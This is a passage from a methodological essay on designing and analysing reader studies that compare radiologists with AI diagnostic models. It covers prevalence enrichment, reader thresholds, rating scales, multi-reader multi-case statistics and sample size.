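Only the reader's threshold differs between the first two rows. The reader is at a different operating point on the same ROC curve, so the AUC stays the same. In the last row, the reader is worse at telling the patients apart and so is on a lower curve.

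Loosening the threshold is sensible when the event rate is high. If half the patients are event patients, a borderline exam is more likely to belong to one of them, so a positive call is more likely to be correct. The looser threshold makes the reader's sensitivity and specificity unrepresentative of the clinic, but it does not distort a comparison of AUCs, such as the one at NYU, as long as it stays the same throughout the study. A change in the reader's ability would affect comparisons of AUCs as well as comparisons of sensitivity and specificity.

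### Rereading mammograms when half show cancer

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists reread 758 screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of the mammogram, and the other half stayed healthy. The team also had the decisions of the radiologists who first read these mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

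Two radiologists read each exam in Swedish screening. If either flags it, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the study, three radiologists followed this procedure. Two shared the first reads, and the third did all the second reads. They read all the exams without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The AI was a commercial system that scores exams from 0 to 100. An earlier study had set its threshold at 40 to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening.

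The table gives the results before the discussion, counting an exam as flagged if either reader flagged it.

| Who read the exams | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of exams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screeners | 64% (241 of 379) | 96% (362 of 379) | 34% |
| Study readers without AI | 84% (318 of 379) | 67% (253 of 379) | 59% |
| Study readers with AI | 78% (295 of 379) | 85% (322 of 379) | 46% |
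| AI alone | 69% (261 of 379) | 96% (364 of 379) | 36% |

After discussion, the original screeners' sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%, while the study readers without AI had 81% and 67%. (The abstract gives the 98% as 323 of 379, which is a misprint for the 373 in the paper's table.)

The AI's answers are the same in both comparisons, but whether it does better than the radiologists depends on which human row we use. Compared with the original screeners, it found 20 more cancers and raised two fewer false alarms. Compared with the study readers, it missed 57 more cancers and raised 111 fewer false alarms, and whether that is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is relative to a false alarm. Someone who saw only the enriched study could truthfully report that the AI was much less sensitive than radiologists. Both comparisons are also slightly unfair to a single radiologist,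 because each human row combines two readers.

The study readers seem to have been worse at recognising cancer than the original screeners, as well as using a looser threshold. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the original screeners had a d′ of about 2.0. Loosening their threshold until specificity fell to 67% should then have raised their sensitivity to 95%, but the study readers reached only 84%.

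However, this inference assumes that readers' impressions of cancer patients and healthy people are equally spread out. Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection with cancer rates from 0.9 to 476 per 1,000. Calculated under that assumption, d′ fell from 3.9 where cancer was rare to 1.4 where it was common. Kundel proposed that the readers may have had similar ability. If impressions of cancer patients are more spread out than those of healthy people, the ROC curve plotted in standard deviations is a line with a slope below 1, perhaps 0.6. On such a curve, a stricter threshold alone raises the calculated d′. With a slope of 0.6, the sensitivity we would expect from the Swedish readers drops from 95% to 87%, close to the 84% they achieved. A shift in threshold could therefore explain nearly all of the change.

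It isn't certain that the cancer rate caused this shift. The study readers were not the original screeners, and they lacked older mammograms, biopsy history and information about symptoms. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, earlier research mostly found that older mammograms improve specificity without affecting sensitivity. The lack of them could therefore explain some of the fall in specificity, but probably not the 20-point rise in sensitivity. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how many exams showed cancer and lowered their thresholds without meaning to. Nobody had told the readers the cancer rate, but two of the three also co-wrote the paper and may have had some idea of it.

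The results with AI complicate the earlier suggestion that enrichment should distort a comparison of aided with unaided readers less, because it affects both. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, so using it seems to have made the readers read more as radiologists do in the clinic. Their specificity rose by 18 points and their sensitivity fell by 6. After discussion, they missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed without it. Radiologists whose specificity is already 96% cannot gain 18 points, so the benefit would be very different in practice, and the harm might be too.

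### The same exams in the clinic and the laboratory

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues removed one of these confounders by having the same radiologists read the same exams in both settings. Nine experienced radiologists reread in the laboratory mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (P < 0.01). A laboratory comparison with a model would therefore have underrated these radiologists and exaggerated how much they vary.

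*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, which hid 50 cancers and 50 normal exams in ordinary screening work, suggests the opposite. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, not a significant difference.

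With so few extra false alarms, a looser threshold alone would normally have raised sensitivity from the clinical 70% to about 77%. The readers reached 88% in the laboratory, perhaps because they searched more carefully there. But each group had only 50 exams, and in the clinic a single radiologist from a practice of 14 read each exam, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found closer agreement between readings in the clinic and in the laboratory. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 mammograms they had reported in the clinic, about 10% of which showed cancer. Agreement with the original reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 when readers used their own clinic's workstations, 0.73 in a laboratory, and 0.69 in a laboratory without older images. Five other readers read one set twice under identical conditions,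 and their two readings agreed at 0.77. Changing the setting therefore altered decisions only slightly more than rereading the exams did.

Median sensitivity was higher in the test sets than in the clinic, but this may be an artefact. The team chose how many of the cancers in each set the reader had found or missed in the clinic. Five of the ten sets had ten found and ten missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at 50% for those sets. A reader who normally finds more than half of such cancers will tend to score above 50% on the next reading, whether it is in a test or in the clinic.

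| Comparison | Same radiologists in both settings? | Cancer rate in the study | Study reading compared with clinical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | No | 50% | Much higher sensitivity, much lower specificity |
| *The "laboratory" effect* | Yes | Enriched | Worse overall, more variation between readers |
| *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* | Partly | 50% | Much higher sensitivity, no significant change in specificity |
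| Soh and colleagues | Yes | About 10% | Similar decisions, perhaps higher sensitivity |

Differences in the available information probably explain part of the conflict. Soh and colleagues point out that in two earlier studies where sensitivity was higher in the clinic, readers had extra help only there. One study's readers had computer-aided diagnosis, and the other's had ultrasound and magnified images. The cancer rate may matter too, since reading was most like clinical practice in the set with the lowest known rate.

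Where radiologists do the reading seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference in performance, though different people read in each setting. Soh and colleagues also found almost the same agreement in both settings.

### Changing only the event rate

To isolate the prevalence effect, an experiment has to keep the setting fixed and vary the event rate. Few experiments have done this. In *Systematic review*, Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) searched the literature up to March 2010 and found three such experiments, two of which came from the same group and had the same design.

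That group, led by Gur, published its first results in 2003. Fourteen readers interpreted sets of chest images in which between 2% and 28% showed a given abnormality, and the event rate had no significant effect on the AUC. In a second analysis in 2007, the group found that readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when the rate was 2% than when it was 28%. The readers therefore ranked the exams about equally well at different rates but used the rating scale differently. Boone and colleagues caution that 28% is well below the enrichment that many studies use.

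In the remaining experiment, by Egglin and a colleague in 1996, six readers looked for blood clots in 24 angiograms of the lungs. Raising the share of angiograms with clots from 20% to 60% increased the readers' sensitivity from 60% to 75%. This fits the Swedish result, but 24 exams is a tiny sample.

The change in confidence in Gur's experiment is odd, because it suggests readers were looser when abnormalities were rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They asked members of the public to judge whether coloured dots were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. People became stricter as blue dots grew rare if they were told after each dot whether they were right, but the same people became looser when they got no feedback. Their ability to tell the colours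 apart stayed about the same either way.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and compensate by saying "yes" more, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. Radiologists get some feedback in the clinic, for example when a woman they recalled turns out to be healthy, but usually none during a reader study. Judging coloured dots is very different from reading mammograms, so the same mechanism may not apply to radiologists. If it does, they might bring a strict threshold from the clinic and then adjust it in a direction that is hard to predict.

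Other experiments keep the exams the same and change only what radiologists are told about them. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the X-rays showed lung nodules, but the radiologists were told that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal, or were given no number, depending on their group and the day. The stated number made no significant difference to the AUC, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a trade press report. But *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* calculates from this experiment and a similar one that time spent on normal images rose from 8–10 seconds at the lowest stated rate to 17–18 seconds at the highest.

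In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (2016), Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues showed 13 trainee radiologists ten short videos of the inside of the colon, half of them with a polyp. Each trainee watched the same ten videos three times and was told each time that they came from a population where 20%, 50% or 80% of people had an abnormality. The trainees found 71% of the polyps when told 20%, 86% when told 50% and 75% when told 80%. Only the difference between 20% and 50% was significant, and it came mostly from two difficult polyps.

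These studies suggest that the event rate can move readers' thresholds, but not by a predictable amount or always in the same direction. The evidence that it changes their ability is weaker and contradictory. In an enriched study, AUC is therefore a safer basis than sensitivity and specificity for comparing radiologists with a model. If the comparison must use an operating point, researchers can set the model's threshold to match the radiologists' specificity and then compare sensitivities. This also removes most of the effect of a moved threshold, but the result still applies to the radiologists' operating point in the study, which may not be their usual one.

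### From detecting cancer to predicting deterioration

Most of this evidence is about detecting cancer, and the rest is about detecting other findings on images, such as clots or polyps. The radiologists in these experiments were not predicting future events, so applying the results to prognosis is an inference.

Some of the effect may not carry over to prognosis. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) explain in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* that people miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too early. When a radiologist estimates whether a COVID-19 patient will deteriorate, the lung damage is often obvious, and the difficulty is in judging what it means rather than in finding one small hidden spot.

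The shift in threshold probably carries over to predicting deterioration, since Lyu and colleagues found it in a task with no searching. It could even be larger. A clear tumour looks like a tumour at any cancer rate, but a patient's chance of deteriorating is a matter of degree, and readers have little to judge it by except how often such patients deteriorate. Radiologists also have years of practice at deciding whom to recall after a mammogram but none at putting a percentage on deterioration, so they may have no firm threshold for it.

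### Telling readers the event rate

Investigators can tell readers the event rate, say only that the set is enriched, or say nothing. Published studies have done all three.

| Study | What readers heard | Actual cancer rate | Sensitivity without AI | Specificity without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* | About half the lesions are malignant | 50% | 94% | 64% |
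| Shen and colleagues, breast ultrasound | The set is enriched, but not by how much | 7% of breasts | 90% | 81% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, mammography | Nothing | 50% | 84% (two readers) | 67% (two readers) |

*Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound* (Shen, Shamout and colleagues, 2021) also comes from NYU. Its exams were different, so the table can't show whether its vaguer wording kept specificity high. Many of the breasts examined had never needed a biopsy. Among those that had, specificity was 70%, close to the 64% in the study that disclosed the rate.

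A high cancer rate doesn't always come with low specificity either. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the Singapore study in which half the mammograms showed cancer, unaided readers had specificities of 95–97% but sensitivities of only 55–69%. Differences in training, exams or what counted as a positive answer could each explain the contrast with the Swedish study. Comparing published studies therefore can't settle what to tell readers about the rate, and Boone and colleagues found no research that directly tested the effect of concealing it.

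The traditional advice is that readers should not know how common the abnormality is. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* argues for telling them, because this reduces the distortion of their thresholds that undisclosed enrichment causes. In a prognostic study that asks for probabilities, the case for telling them is stronger than the case against, because nobody can give a sensible probability without some idea of the event rate.

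Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have the event, and one patient's X-ray implies a 20% risk. The image multiplies the estimated odds of the event by 4.75. Readers who interpret the image this way but assume different event rates in the study set should give very different risk estimates.

| Event rate the reader assumes | Stated risk for the same X-ray |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the clinic | 20% |
| 20%, a guess at the enrichment | 54% |
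| 50%, the actual rate in the study | 83% |

All three answers are correct for the rate assumed. If the investigators told every reader that the rate is 50%, they can convert the 83% back to 20% by dividing the odds by 19. If they said only that the set is enriched, each reader privately guesses the rate, and the answers can't be converted reliably. If they said nothing, some readers will start from the clinic's rate and revise it as they go. The same issue arises with software. Horsch (2003), in *Prevalence-modified Estimation of Computer-determined Probabilities of Malignancy for CAD*, studied whether adjusting a computer's probabilities for the cancer rate helps radiologists, because one of the classifiers had been trained on a database where 19% of cases were cancer.

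Revising the assumed event rate partway through is the worst case, because it can lower the AUC as well. For example, a reader with a true AUC of 0.75 might assume a 20% event rate for the first half of a randomly ordered set, then realise that it is 50% and quadruple the odds in every later answer. The ranking within each half is as good as before, but non-event patients from the second half now often score above event patients from the first. If the bell curves for event and non-event patients are equally wide, the overall AUC falls to about 0.70. That loss is two-thirds the size of the image model's lead over the averaged radiologists at 96 hours in the NYU study. Real readers would probably adjust less abruptly and less completely, but the model doesn't adjust at all, so only the radiologists' AUC can fall in this way.

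Researchers can also tell readers to answer as if the patients came from an ordinary clinic. Gur's group similarly asked readers to treat the exams as screening tests. This gives all readers the same starting point without revealing the actual rate of bad outcomes, and their answers need no conversion. But it works only if readers can keep ignoring how many patients look very ill, which gets harder when half of them clearly do. If the study collects percentages, it seems better to tell readers the actual rate and record exactly what they were told. If it collects only yes-or-no decisions that are meant to resemble clinical ones, there is more reason to withhold the rate, but no good evidence that withholding it works.

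### Practice exams, order and session length

A practice round before the scored exams lets readers get used to the rating scale and settle on a threshold. There is little evidence that it improves accuracy. In a 1990 experiment that Boone and colleagues summarise, training four readers to use the whole rating scale had no significant effect for two chest abnormalities, but it affected two readers' accuracy for lung nodules.

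The mix of practice exams can keep affecting readers after practice ends. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used shapes instead of colours, people who had first done the task with feedback and few targets remained reluctant to report a target afterwards, even without feedback. If the readers know that half the scored patients had the event, half the practice patients should have had it too. The practice patients must not appear in the scored set.

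Readers also change during a session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed six enriched reader studies and found that readers sped up in all of those with timing data, taking 9–23% less time per exam as the session went on. Their accuracy changed most in the long sessions:

| Exams in one session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 points | Increased |
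| 100 chest X-rays | −8 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 50 mammograms | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 27 mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |

In the three longest sessions, readers called fewer exams positive as time went on, even though half the exams were abnormal. If they had been learning that abnormalities were common and loosening their thresholds, they should have called more exams positive. Fatigue or impatience seems more likely. Something similar happens in clinical work. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million screening readings in Norway and found that both true and false positives became less common later in a batch. A study therefore shouldn't try to eliminate this decline completely.

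Investigators can still prevent the order from favouring particular patients by giving each reader the exams in a different random order, so that no patient always comes last. They should also avoid clusters of event patients, because a run of them might change what the reader expects next. Short sessions help too. At 66 seconds per image, a radiologist could read 200 chest X-rays in four sessions of 50, each lasting just under an hour. The investigators could put 25 event patients in each session to keep the event rate constant.

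## Collecting ratings and testing the difference

Investigators have to decide what readers will record for each exam, usually a yes-or-no decision, a clinical category, or a probability from 0 to 100. They also need a statistical test that allows for chance differences between readers as well as between patients.

### How coarse answers penalise readers

A yes-or-no decision resembles clinical work, but it gives only one operating point. Software computes an AUC from that point by joining it with straight lines to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC plot. The resulting AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

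Suppose a radiologist's true AUC is 0.80, and the bell curves for event and non-event patients are equally wide. Their centres are then 1.19 standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity are both 72%, so the AUC calculated from the yes-or-no answers is 0.72. A model with the same ability produces a continuous score and keeps its AUC of 0.80. Its apparent lead of 0.08 is entirely due to limiting the radiologist to yes-or-no answers.

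| What the reader records | Calculated AUC |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, strict threshold (95% specificity) | 0.64 |
| Yes or no, threshold halfway between the groups | 0.72 |
| Three evenly spaced categories | 0.76 |
| Five evenly spaced categories | 0.79 |
| A fine scale, fully used | 0.80 |

Five categories recover most of the loss if the reader uses all five. A reader who only ever answers 10%, 50% or 90% is using a three-category scale, even if the form allows more answers.

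*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports AUCs of 0.74 for radiologists and 0.80 for an AI system. Each AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity (69.9% and 77.6% for the radiologists, 67.1% and 93.0% for the AI), so each seems to come from a single yes-or-no cutoff. This method treats the radiologists and the AI alike but probably understates both AUCs. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, the two operating points lie on ROC curves with AUCs of about 0.82 for the radiologists and 0.91 for the AI.

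Radiologists are more familiar with clinical categories than with percentages, and mammography has a standard set called BI-RADS. Because these categories exist to guide the next step in a patient's care, they may be too broad to rank patients well. BI-RADS 0 also has no natural place in the order, because it means "incomplete". Radiologists have no equivalent scale for the risk that a patient will deteriorate.

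The FDA suggests using a 7-point or 100-point scale for ROC analysis and training readers to use it. It recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from an explicit clinical decision instead of applying a cutoff to the ratings afterwards. A reader can give the decision first and then a rating consistent with it. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected both a continuous score and a recall decision from every reader.

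Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, object to fine scales for tasks that doctors normally answer with yes or no. Readers have little experience with such scales, and the unfamiliar task could create a laboratory effect. This argument is good for cancer detection but weaker for prognosis, because radiologists don't routinely give a yes-or-no answer about deterioration either.

Researchers can also use probabilities to check whether a reader's confidence is justified. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 314,400 probabilities that 227 radiologists gave for findings on chest X-rays. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more with AI help. Martin counted any probability above 50% as a positive answer, which is reasonable for deciding whether a finding is present. That cutoff could be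 badly wrong for prognosis, because a doctor may want to monitor a patient closely at a 20% risk. Researchers should therefore ask each reader for a probability and whether they would recommend close monitoring.

### Matching the model's threshold to the readers

A hospital that wants alerts has to choose a threshold. If the model has higher sensitivity than the radiologists but lower specificity, the two operating points don't show which is better at distinguishing patients who will have a bad outcome from those who won't. Matching specificity and comparing sensitivities, as suggested earlier, solves this, and so does matching sensitivity and comparing specificities.

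*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared AI with radiologists on 249,402 Danish screenings. With the AI's sensitivity matched to the first readers' average, its specificity was 97.5% and theirs was 97.7%. The AI and the readers found almost the same number of cancers, but not the same ones. The AI flagged 1,166 of the cancers detected at screening and 126 of those that appeared between screenings, while the readers flagged 1,252 and 39. Part of the readers' lead on screen-detected cancers is built in, because a cancer only counts as screen-detected if the screening radiologists acted on it.

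The model's threshold should come from data outside the study set. If investigators try every threshold on the study set and keep the one with the best average of sensitivity and specificity, part of the model's measured performance will be luck. For a model with an AUC of 0.80 and 100 patients in each group, I estimate that this inflates the average by two to three percentage points. The radiologists don't get this advantage, because they give their answers before anyone knows which threshold would have worked best.

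Matching specificity on the study set causes less bias, but it makes the ordinary margin of error too narrow. Suppose investigators use the 100 non-event patients to set this model's threshold at 80% specificity. The model's true sensitivity at 80% specificity is 64%, and an ordinary calculation gives a margin of error of about 9 points. That calculation ignores the fact that another 100 non-event patients would have produced a different threshold. Including that uncertainty widens the margin to about 14 points.

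Investigators can set the model's threshold on its development data or on patients from the source cohort who are not in the reader sample. The Swedish mammography study used a threshold from earlier work. Investigators don't know the radiologists' specificity in the study until the reading is finished, so they can choose a target specificity beforehand, estimate the radiologists' specificity in a pilot, or match the model to the radiologists on the study set and repeat the matching every time they resample the data.

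Reusing a test set causes a similar problem even if nobody deliberately adjusts the threshold. The FDA warns that software and readers can become tuned to a test set after several studies. It recommends limiting how often a study can reuse each exam, logging access and letting developers see only summary results.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The radiologists' average AUC would be different with other patients, and also with other radiologists. MRMC analysis accounts for both. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain the most widely used approach, the Obuchowski–Rockette model. For two imaging techniques, or "tests", it describes the AUC of reader j with test i as:

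θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall average AUC, and τᵢ is the amount that test i adds or subtracts.
- Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is the extra amount that reader j gains or loses with test i.
- εᵢⱼ is error from the choice of patients and from the reader's own inconsistency.

The errors are related because everyone reads the same patients. If the sample happens to include many easy patients, every reader's AUC tends to be too high. The model therefore includes three covariances, which measure how much two errors rise and fall together. Cov₁ is for one reader using both tests, Cov₂ is for two readers using the same test, and Cov₃ is for two readers using different tests.

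An AI model is a single algorithm, so there is no group of AI readers to average. Chakraborty, in *Standalone CAD*, solves this by subtracting the algorithm's AUC from each radiologist's AUC and analysing the differences. The equation becomes:

Dⱼ = Δ + Rⱼ + εⱼ

Here Δ is the average radiologist's lead over the algorithm. Chakraborty applies this to mammography data in which nine radiologists had an average AUC of 0.849 and a detection program had 0.817. The calculation goes as follows:

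1. Subtract 0.817 from each radiologist's AUC. The average difference is 0.032.
2. Calculate the variance of the nine differences, S², which is 0.000878.
3. Leave out one patient at a time and recalculate all nine differences, a method called the jackknife. The amount by which the differences move together gives Cov₂, which is 0.000924.
4. Combine the two sources of uncertainty, with J as the number of readers: SE² = S²/J + Cov₂ = 0.000098 + 0.000924. The standard error is 0.032.
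5. Calculate the 95% confidence interval, which runs from −0.031 to 0.094 (P = 0.32).

For step 5, the degrees of freedom are (S² + J × Cov₂)² divided by S⁴/(J − 1), or about 878 here. They determine how many standard errors the interval extends on each side, which is usually about two but can be much larger when there are few readers and they differ a lot.

An analysis that treats the patients as fixed omits Cov₂. The standard error then falls to 0.010 and the P value to 0.012, so the radiologists seem significantly better than the program, even though about 90% of the variance came from the patients. Adding readers can't remove that part of the variance, because the program and all the readers are scored on the same sample of patients.

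Some investigators copy the algorithm's scores so that it looks like a second group of readers, then run ordinary software for comparing two tests. Chakraborty shows that this gives the correct P value. However, it also estimates the variation between radiologists as zero, which makes its output unsuitable for planning another study.

### The U-statistic alternative

The FDA's free *iMRMC* software scores each reader's ranking of every pair of one event patient and one non-event patient, then averages these scores over all pairs and readers to get the reader-averaged AUC. An average over pairs like this is a U-statistic.

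Two pair scores can share a reader, an event patient, a non-event patient, any combination of these, or nothing. The variance of the average AUC depends on how strongly the scores are related in each of these eight cases. The *iMRMC* package estimates this variance from the data, even when readers skip exams or read different sets. With small datasets the estimate is sometimes negative, which is impossible for a true variance and means the study has too little information.

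I don't expect the choice between these methods to matter much in a fully crossed study of reasonable size. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) describes how to simulate two identical tests, so that researchers can check how often a method finds a difference that isn't there. Recent studies often use the Obuchowski–Rockette approach. For example, *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) used it to compare AI with human readers.

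### Resampling patients and readers

Some measures, such as sensitivity at a matched specificity, have no convenient variance formula. For these, investigators can use the *bootstrap*. They draw patients at random from the study, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, and calculate the difference between radiologists and the model on this set. They repeat this thousands of times and take the confidence interval from the spread of the results.

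In an enriched study, researchers should resample event and non-event patients separately. If the design fixed 100 of each, every resample should also have 100 of each. Drawing 200 patients from the combined list would let the number of event patients vary, typically by about seven either way. This variation hardly affects the AUC, but it makes PPV and PR AUC look more uncertain than they are. A study with more than two strata needs a separate draw from each, and all exams from one patient should stay together.

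The bootstrap must also resample the readers to allow for differences between radiologists. This works poorly when there are few readers. With only two, a quarter of the resampled sets contain only the first reader and another quarter only the second, and the bootstrap captures, on average, half of the true variance between readers.

### Two radiologists or radiologists in general

Investigators often resample only the patients and keep the readers fixed. The resulting interval therefore reflects how those readers would do on other patients from the cohort, but not how other radiologists would do. Gallas (2022) explains in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* that a result meant to hold for other readers as well as other patients needs an analysis that accounts for both.

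The NYU confidence intervals are about as wide as patient sampling alone would make them, so they support a claim only about the two radiologists tested. Their AUCs at 96 hours were 0.740 and 0.713. If we treat them as a random sample of radiologists and keep the 200 exams fixed, the margin of error on their average AUC is ±0.17, because two values give a very poor estimate of how much radiologists differ. The Obuchowski–Rockette formula might produce a narrower interval because these two happened to score similarly, but it would still estimate the variation between readers from a single difference.

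*ReXVQA* (2025) has the same problem with three readers. Their accuracies on 200 chest X-rays were 66%, 70% and 77%, while the best AI model reached 84%. The readers averaged 71%, but the 95% interval for the average radiologist's accuracy runs from 56% to 86%, even before allowing for the choice of X-rays. Because that interval includes 84%, the study can't reliably show that the model beats the average radiologist, although it beat all three readers.

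Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a claim about radiologists in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed, which limits the conclusion to those readers. Their example compares two types of heart-vessel MRI using five readers. It requires 213 patients to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real). Treating the readers as fixed lowers this to 126, because the result no longer has to generalize to other readers.

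Panels can be much larger. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared an AI algorithm with 1,258 trained readers. With that many readers, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the mammograms rather than from variation between readers.

### Which average to compare with

"The radiologists' AUC" can mean several things. Suppose every radiologist has an AUC of 0.75, and any two radiologists' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 within each outcome group.

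| Calculation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of the radiologists' AUCs | 0.75 |
| AUC of two radiologists' average rating | 0.78 |
| AUC of ten radiologists' average rating | 0.82 |
| One pooled ROC curve from two radiologists, one of whom rates every patient one standard deviation higher | 0.73 |

The average of the radiologists' AUCs describes a typical radiologist working alone, and is usually the right comparison. Averaging their ratings first and then computing one AUC, as the NYU paper apparently did, describes a panel. A model with an AUC of 0.78 would beat a typical radiologist, tie with a panel of two and lose to a panel of ten.

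The pooled curve treats all ratings as if they came from one reader. Pooling lowers the AUC when readers use the scale differently, even if each ranks patients equally well. The pooled curve is seldom useful for comparing a model with radiologists because it doesn't represent how any single radiologist reads.

When radiologists give yes-or-no answers, averaging their sensitivities and specificities can understate their skill. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that decision thresholds vary from person to person. Suppose two radiologists share an ROC curve with an AUC of 0.80. The stricter one has a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 90%, and the other has 90% and 46%. Both averages are 68%, but a radiologist on that curve with a specificity of 68% would have a sensitivity of 76%. An equally skilled model would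 therefore seem eight points more sensitive than the "average radiologist" at the same specificity.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review that found at least 70% of studies comparing people with AI used averages of this kind. They recommend fitting a summary ROC curve through the readers' operating points, as researchers do when combining studies of a diagnostic test. In a well-known study of skin cancer, the AI had an AUC of 0.94 and the average dermatologist's operating point was below its curve, but the summary curve for the 22 dermatologists had an AUC of 0.97.

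I would treat the 0.97 cautiously. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated most of their data by eye from published figures, and a summary curve can only estimate performance at thresholds that no reader used. Such a curve also works best when readers differ mainly in how strict they are. But Oakden-Rayner and Palmer are right to criticize the simple average, and collecting finer ratings avoids the problem.

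### Testing several time windows

If a model and the radiologists are equally good, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%. The four NYU windows overlap, so the chance would be lower there, but still above 5%.

Choosing one main window in advance avoids the problem. Investigators who want to make claims about all four can test each at 1.25%, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5% but makes real differences harder to detect. Alternatively, they can test the windows in an order fixed in advance, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first non-significant result. They might start with 96 hours because it has the most events.

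Researchers also need to choose the measure before they see the results. In Chakraborty's data, the radiologists located more cancers than the program did. The difference had a P value of 0.67 when the false-positive rate was 5% and 0.042 when it was 20%. Someone who saw both results first could pick the rate that supported the conclusion they wanted. The FDA recommends a full analysis plan before the study, with an adjustment for multiple claims about subgroups.

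### Why overlapping intervals don't show that two sides are comparable

Investigators use a *superiority* test to find out whether the model is better than the radiologists, and a *non-inferiority* test to find out whether it is worse by less than a chosen margin, if at all. They can conclude superiority if the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's AUC minus the radiologists' AUC is above zero, and non-inferiority with a margin of 0.05 if the whole interval is above −0.05.

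*Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* compared an AI system with 18 radiologists on breast scans. The AI's AUC was 0.007 higher, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.062, and the paper reports non-inferiority with a P value of 0.81. That P value fits an ordinary test for any difference, where a high value means only that the study didn't find one. The interval does support non-inferiority with a margin of 0.05 (the P value would be about 0.02), but not with a margin of 0.04.

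Investigators should therefore choose the margin before they see the results and justify it clinically. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so if radiologists have an AUC of 0.74, a margin of 0.05 is about a fifth of their advantage over chance.

Many papers call two results comparable because the difference is small or the intervals overlap, without calculating an interval for the difference itself. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) concludes that its AI "matches senior radiologists" from scores of 52.9% and 51.1%, in a study with six readers across three levels of experience. Without an interval for the difference, we can't tell whether the AI could be much worse or much better.

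Two AUCs can also differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. The radiologists and the model score the same patients, so a sample with unusually easy cases tends to raise both AUCs, and part of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. At 96 hours, the NYU model led the averaged radiologists by 0.067, and their published intervals overlap. If the errors in the two AUCs are uncorrelated, the interval for this lead is −0.02 to 0.16. If the correlation is 0.5, the interval is 0.004 to 0.13, and the lead would be significant for those two radiologists.

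At 24 hours, the two AUCs were identical. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference would extend about 0.09 on either side of zero, so either could be substantially better. The paper should have reported an interval for each difference. The raw ratings would be enough to calculate one.

### How many readers and patients a study needs

The mammography data analysed by Chakraborty can help plan a new comparison of radiologists with an algorithm. I assume that the variance figures come from 200 patients, 40% of them with cancer, as in the study they resemble. Uncertainty from patients shrinks as their number, N, rises, while real differences between readers shrink only with more readers, J:

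SE² = [0.000402 + 0.000476 × 200/N] / J + 0.000924 × 200/N

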